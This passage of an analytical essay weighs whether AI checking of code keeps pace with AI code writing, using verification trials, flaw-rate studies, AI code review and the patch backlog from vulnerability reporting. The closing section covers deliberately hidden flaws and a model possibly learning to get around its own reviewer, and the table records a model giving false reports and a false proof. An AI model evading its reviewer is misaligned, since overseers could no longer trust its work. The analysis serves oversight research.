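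| Delayed reserve change | March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary review | Missed, with false reports |
| Delayed reserve change | March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review with an old proof of a different design | Found |
| Delayed reserve change | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary review | Found |
| Unrecorded balance | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review of the code and design document, repeated | Missed |
| Unrecorded balance | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Sketch a proof from the formal specification | Missed, with a false proof |
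| Unrecorded balance | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Find a counterexample, in the same conversation | Found |

Formal material helped in every case where a model had first missed a flaw, but most rows record a single attempt. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found the first flaw without any formal help, though the company can't rule out that its earlier proofs were in their training data. The trials on the second flaw also don't separate the effect of the specification from that of asking for a counterexample.

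Category Labs has invested in formal verification since early 2025, and its article invites specialists to apply for jobs. It tested the models on flaws that its proofs had exposed or, in its view, would have exposed, so the trials provide little evidence about flaws that a specification would miss. In another trial, Opus 4.8 overlooked an error that the company's proof had exposed but found a different bug in a function that nobody had proved anything about.

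Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is another reason for caution. It compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and concluded that the simplest worked best.

### How searching and proving help each other

Runtime Verification combined both methods on the part of Linux that reads descriptions of video formats from USB cameras. This parser had a buffer overflow in 2008 and a similar flaw in 2024 that attackers used to unlock phones. The parser first counts the items in a description to decide how much memory to reserve, then goes through them again to write the data. The 2024 flaw arose because the second pass could write more than the first had counted.

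In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) explains how her team rewrote the parser in Rust with AI help and ran both versions on the same inputs. After some corrections, the two agreed on all 54,019 inputs. This is much weaker than a proof that they always agree, but it is an easy way to catch translation errors.

The comparison also led the researchers to a real bug in Linux. One early disagreement was over the size of a video frame, and it disappeared when the team compiled the C code with the same settings as Linux. The researchers then noticed that the size both versions now gave was wrong. The product could exceed the largest 32-bit integer, so Linux could record a size that was far too small, or even zero. Comparing the two versions could no longer reveal this, and a proof that the Rust code never misuses memory wouldn't have revealed it either.

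The team then proved in Lean that the first pass never counts fewer items than the second one writes, which rules out the 2024 flaw in the Rust version for every input. An AI prover had found a counterexample to the team's first attempt at this statement, a case in which a running total could overflow. The team added the missing condition before building anything on the false statement. They have not yet finished a larger proof that the parser never panics on valid input.

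Searching for counterexamples first also saves time. Category Labs says that its agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

A specification, in turn, lets a bug-finder detect mistakes that cause no crash, such as a fee that an account can't pay. A proof attempt also has to cover every case, including cases that no fuzzer has tried and no reviewer has considered, which is how the 11 bugs in xv6 were found.

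Once code has been proved free of a certain kind of failure, nobody needs to keep searching it for that kind. Testers can concentrate on the unproved code, the runtime, the processor model, and whether the theorem states the intended property. Claude spent a weekend on lean-zip and found flaws in both the unproved code and the runtime.

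## Whether checking gains on writing

Proofs still cover only a small part of the software people use, and AI adds more code every day. Premise 5 is that AI's checking improves at least as fast as its writing. Three quantities determine how many flaws get through:

escaping flaws = lines written × flaws per line × share of flaws not caught

Suppose a company writes 100,000 lines of code a month with one flaw per 1,000 lines, and its checks catch 80 percent of the flaws. AI then multiplies its output by ten, and better tools raise the share caught to 95 percent. The table shows how many flaws the checks then miss, and two ways to bring that number back to its original level.

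| | Lines per month | Flaws written | Share caught | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Ten times the code, better checks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Breaking even through checks alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 20 |
| Breaking even through cleaner code | 1,000,000 | 400 | 95% | 20 |

The checks have improved a great deal, but 2.5 times as many flaws get past them. If the code gets no cleaner, the share of flaws that the checks miss has to shrink by the same factor as output grows, here from 20 percent to 2 percent, to keep the number of missed flaws from rising.

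Each line is still safer than before, with one escaped flaw per 20,000 lines instead of one per 5,000. Someone using a single program of fixed size is therefore better off, but a company that runs all one million lines is worse off, because an attacker can use any of the 50 flaws. So Premise 5 can be true per line of code but false in total.

Companies and researchers have measured the first quantity fairly well, but they have measured the second mostly on short exercises and the third almost entirely on already known flaws. No company seems to have published all three for the same code.

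### How much more code there is

The share of code that AI writes has risen quickly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29 to 30 percent of the Python functions that US contributors put on GitHub. At Google, AI wrote 75 percent of new code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026).

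But the calculation depends on the growth in total output, and AI could write most of a company's code without the company producing more code overall. In the 2024 estimate, developers who adopted AI contributed only 3.6 percent more code per quarter.

Growth has been much faster since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. That overstatement matters less when counting flaws, because unnecessary code can contain flaws too, though some of the extra code may be for experimental tools that customers never use.

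*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor nearly tripled, rising 183 percent. If a project's checks caught 80 percent of flaws to begin with, they would now have to catch about 93 percent to let through no more flaws than before. With Anthropic's eightfold growth, they would have to catch 97.5 percent.

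Individual changes are also getting bigger, which gives a reviewer more to understand at once. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of AI agents on GitHub, found that the largest changes were almost twice as common among AI-assisted changes as among human ones.

In an extreme case from November 2026, somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. Stenberg points out that they could use curl's code, documentation and thousands of tests. During the same weeks, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, and the Rust version has none of those fixes.

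### How many flaws AI-written code contains

In tests, AI models have often written vulnerable code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave seven models 500 security-sensitive programming tasks each, and between 48 and 62 percent of the results were vulnerable. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another test in which 45 percent of samples failed and newer models did no better than older ones.

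*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the trend, is more encouraging. It compared 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive generations from each. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short tasks, from prompts that didn't mention security. The researchers then ran every program twice, once to see whether it worked and once with an input designed to exploit a likely mistake.

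Every company's newest generation of models wrote a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure than its first generation did. Among OpenAI's main models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30 percent for GPT-4o to 10 percent for GPT-5, and was 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of working but insecure programs among the newest main models, 28 percent, barely lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's two years earlier. But far more of the newer model's programs worked, and the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44 percent to 30 percent.

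Newer models also made some mistakes that older ones had avoided. In one task, the program had to search a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Older models wrote a plain text search. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small formula that can describe many strings at once. This makes the search more capable, but it also lets an attacker supply an expression that takes the program an extremely long time to evaluate.

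Some flaws depend more on the programmer's tools than on the model. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73 percent of the working programs in Go were insecure but only 4 percent of those in Python. Python's library won't run unless the programmer specifies which signature method to accept, so nearly every model specified one. A better-designed library can therefore reduce flaws per line without any improvement in AI. A safer language can also reduce them, though not always by much. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities from 2026.

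The researchers chose tasks that invite security mistakes, so none of these percentages is a rate for ordinary software. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a study of real GitHub files, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of the Python files developers had credited to AI.

There is also evidence that AI's changes cause less trouble than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed Claude Code's changes 32 percent less often than human changes. It also found that when people fixed a bug, Claude Code had been the last to change the same file only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. However, this method counts only fixes by people, so it misses any bug that Claude wrote and a developer then asked Claude to fix. AI-written code is also new, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for decades.

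The most useful comparison for this calculation is between AI-written code and the code people used to write. Anthropic says that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. These are opinions about general quality, reported by a company that sells the model. But if they also hold for flaws, the number of flaws per line has hardly changed, and checking has to improve enough to offset all of the growth in output.

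### What AI review catches before release

AI companies now have AI review code before it becomes part of their products. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes OpenAI's system, which reviews every change proposed inside the company. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer can open the rest of the project and run code, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change.

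OpenAI gave up some recall to get higher precision. A comment is worth making only if the damage it is likely to prevent outweighs the time a developer spends checking it and the harm a false alarm might do. Developers tend to stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. A commercial reviewer may therefore leave out a suspected bug that a security researcher would want reported.

The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. These figures show that the reviewer catches real problems in AI-written code, but they don't measure what share of those problems it catches.

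OpenAI did test recall, using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found many of the serious ones, even when it used far less computing than was used to write the code. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change can take a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one good guess and a test. But the test set leaves out every problem that the earlier reviewer missed, so it can't measure how many problems remain after a review. OpenAI warns that teams might start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

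Anthropic's evidence is better suited to this calculation. It ran its AI reviewer on old code and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Those bugs had got past all of Anthropic's existing checks, so with AI review about two-thirds as many such bugs would have escaped. If the company writes eight times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, times as many will escape as before. To keep that number from rising, the code would need to have 81 percent fewer flaws per line.

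This estimate may be too pessimistic. Bugs that cause incidents are probably harder to catch than most, and the reviewer has probably improved since Anthropic published the figure in June 2026. OpenAI says that fewer of its merged changes now need a later bug fix, though it gives no numbers. But the estimate could instead be too optimistic, because it assumes that human reviewers still catch as many flaws per line as they used to.

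### Whether people can still follow the code

Bodkin and colleagues found signs that human reviewers are paying less attention to each line of code. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per line on changes with traces of AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes without such traces. Contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more lines.

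Cleaner code would also need fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may now raise many points before a person looks. Human reviewers still looked at about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI. But for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share that anyone reviewed fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

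Mozilla raised the risk in a footnote that AI-written programs could outgrow human understanding, and it calls human-comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain." If programs became that hard to understand, writing more code could lower the share of flaws caught, so a company couldn't count on improving its checks while its output grows.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. The auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. No company has tried this yet.

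### From discovery to repair

A flaw that has been found but not fixed can still do harm, so the calculation should count it among those that escape. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how many such flaws there can be. The table compares Anthropic's May and November totals for open-source software.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
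| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

On an average day in this period, Claude found 91 candidates, Anthropic reported 21 flaws, and maintainers patched three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Many of the unreported candidates will be duplicates and a few will be false, but reviewing them still takes time.

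Anthropic also estimated in May that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the gap between reports and patches arose because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

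Anthropic's dashboard and ledger give different counts of the flaws that maintainers have fixed. In September, Garrity noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By November, the dashboard listed 629 and the ledger 217. VulnCheck used the ledger to argue that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard count rose by 208 over about the same period.

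On the dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix appears after it reports the flaw. It publishes the CVE numbers only after the disclosure period ends, and Garrity found that it had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. The ledger therefore probably lags behind the dashboard, but Anthropic hasn't fully explained the difference between the two counts. Both may also be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Even by the higher count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported.

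Delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

### curl's month off and its new rules

The curl maintainers' problem is now dealing with reports that are usually right. They accepted five vulnerabilities from the OSS Scanner's November reports and also had 36 ordinary bugs to deal with. When Stenberg wrote about the reports, 11 problems were still waiting. He had entered the reports into curl's public tracker over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. He is considering leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial.

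The maintainers had already tried refusing all vulnerability reports for a month, in July 2026, which Stenberg called a "summer of bliss." One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed changes that had been waiting, returned to neglected parts of the code and took vacations. The CVE Program had told them that they must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but none came up.

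Other projects followed. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped its security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation still published 34 CVEs in September, the most in any month so far. Most people who triage and fix flaws in JavaScript projects are volunteers.

A month off didn't reduce the number of flaws waiting for curl's maintainers. Since October 26 they have handled flaws of low or medium severity in public, partly to share the work with outsiders. Stenberg admits that each report still takes as much work and that attackers will have longer to use a flaw before users get the fix. He considers this acceptable because the public flaws are minor, and he calls the change part of a "survival strategy."

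### Whether the backlog is temporary

Anthropic and Mozilla see these problems as part of cleaning up old code. Developers introduced many of today's flaws years before AI could find them, and each needs fixing only once. Anthropic describes an "interim period" in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. After that, it expects developers to use the same models to catch flaws before release. Mozilla's engineers had to put other work aside to fix 271 flaws for one version of Firefox, but they could see "light at the end of the tunnel."

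Companies can also patch vulnerabilities much faster when they fix their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers have patched about three a day of the flaws that Glasswing reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source repair usually depends on volunteers and careful private reporting. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how many companies were involved, how serious the flaws were, or how many of the patches were correct.

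Curl partly supports this view. Its developers merge only about ten or eleven changes a day, and many of its recent vulnerabilities are years old, so most of the present load seems to come from old code. But in October Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months.

In projects where AI writes much of the code, new flaws that get past review will keep adding to the work after the backlog of old ones is gone. Recording when each flaw was introduced, as curl does, could eventually show whether the backlog is temporary. If it is, the number of flaws found in recent code should stay low as the old ones run out.

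Companies also depend on code they don't own. A bank may repair its own programs in a day and still have to wait for an overworked volunteer to repair a library those programs use. Stenberg continued to support paying customers during curl's month off, so a worried company could have bought a support contract, but none did.

### What carries over to other work

AI's success at finding vulnerabilities may not extend to checking other kinds of work. A vulnerability report often includes an input that anyone can run to confirm the flaw, and some other tasks have a similar test. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without failing fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster, and timing it and running the checks were enough to confirm this.

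Many long tasks have no such test. If an AI spends a week redesigning a company's software or researching a question, its choices may look reasonable until problems appear months later. A checker can point out a false statement or a broken link, but it can't run a test to see whether the AI chose the right question.

A score can also fail to show whether a method will work elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents looked for ways to have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one, and people wrote the rules for scoring the results. Human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, and the agents closed 97 percent. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

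Where no test exists, companies often have another AI judge the work. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. The rise probably reflects real progress, but an AI's judgment is weaker evidence than a reproducible crash.

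### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A checker that shares the writer's blind spots will catch a smaller share of flaws than its record on other people's code suggests. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of the flaws in human-written code, then reviews code it wrote itself. That code has 100 flaws, 20 of them of kinds the model can't detect. If it catches 90 percent of the other 80, it finds 72 and misses 28, instead of the 10 its record would predict.

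OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent are the same underlying model with different tasks. In OpenAI's test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in the agent's code than in human-written code, and the difference was larger when the reviewer had less computing power. The model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code that it makes when writing it. Another possible explanation is that the agent had removed the obvious mistakes before the review, leaving only the harder ones.

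Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a test in which three models received identical programming tasks and made largely the same mistakes. Only three vulnerabilities appeared in just one model's code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly all of their 32 models. When a task involves logging a message, almost none of the models' working solutions remove line breaks from it, so an attacker can add forged log entries. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes such shared errors to training on similar code.

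Models that make the same mistakes when writing code may not have the same blind spots when reviewing it. Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't mention security in their tasks, and a model that overlooks line breaks when writing code might notice them when asked to look for flaws. Sanitizers and proof checkers avoid the risk of shared blind spots because they apply fixed rules instead of learning from other people's code. But they need an exact definition of failure, which much delegated work lacks.

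A checker's record on accidental flaws is also weak evidence of how well it would catch deliberately hidden ones. Programmers don't choose where they make mistakes, so the record is a reasonable guide to future accidents. But someone hiding a flaw can choose a form and place that the checker tends to overlook, so the checker will probably catch a smaller share of hidden flaws. OpenAI looks for signs that its model is learning to get around its own reviewer, but says it has no clean way to measure this directly.
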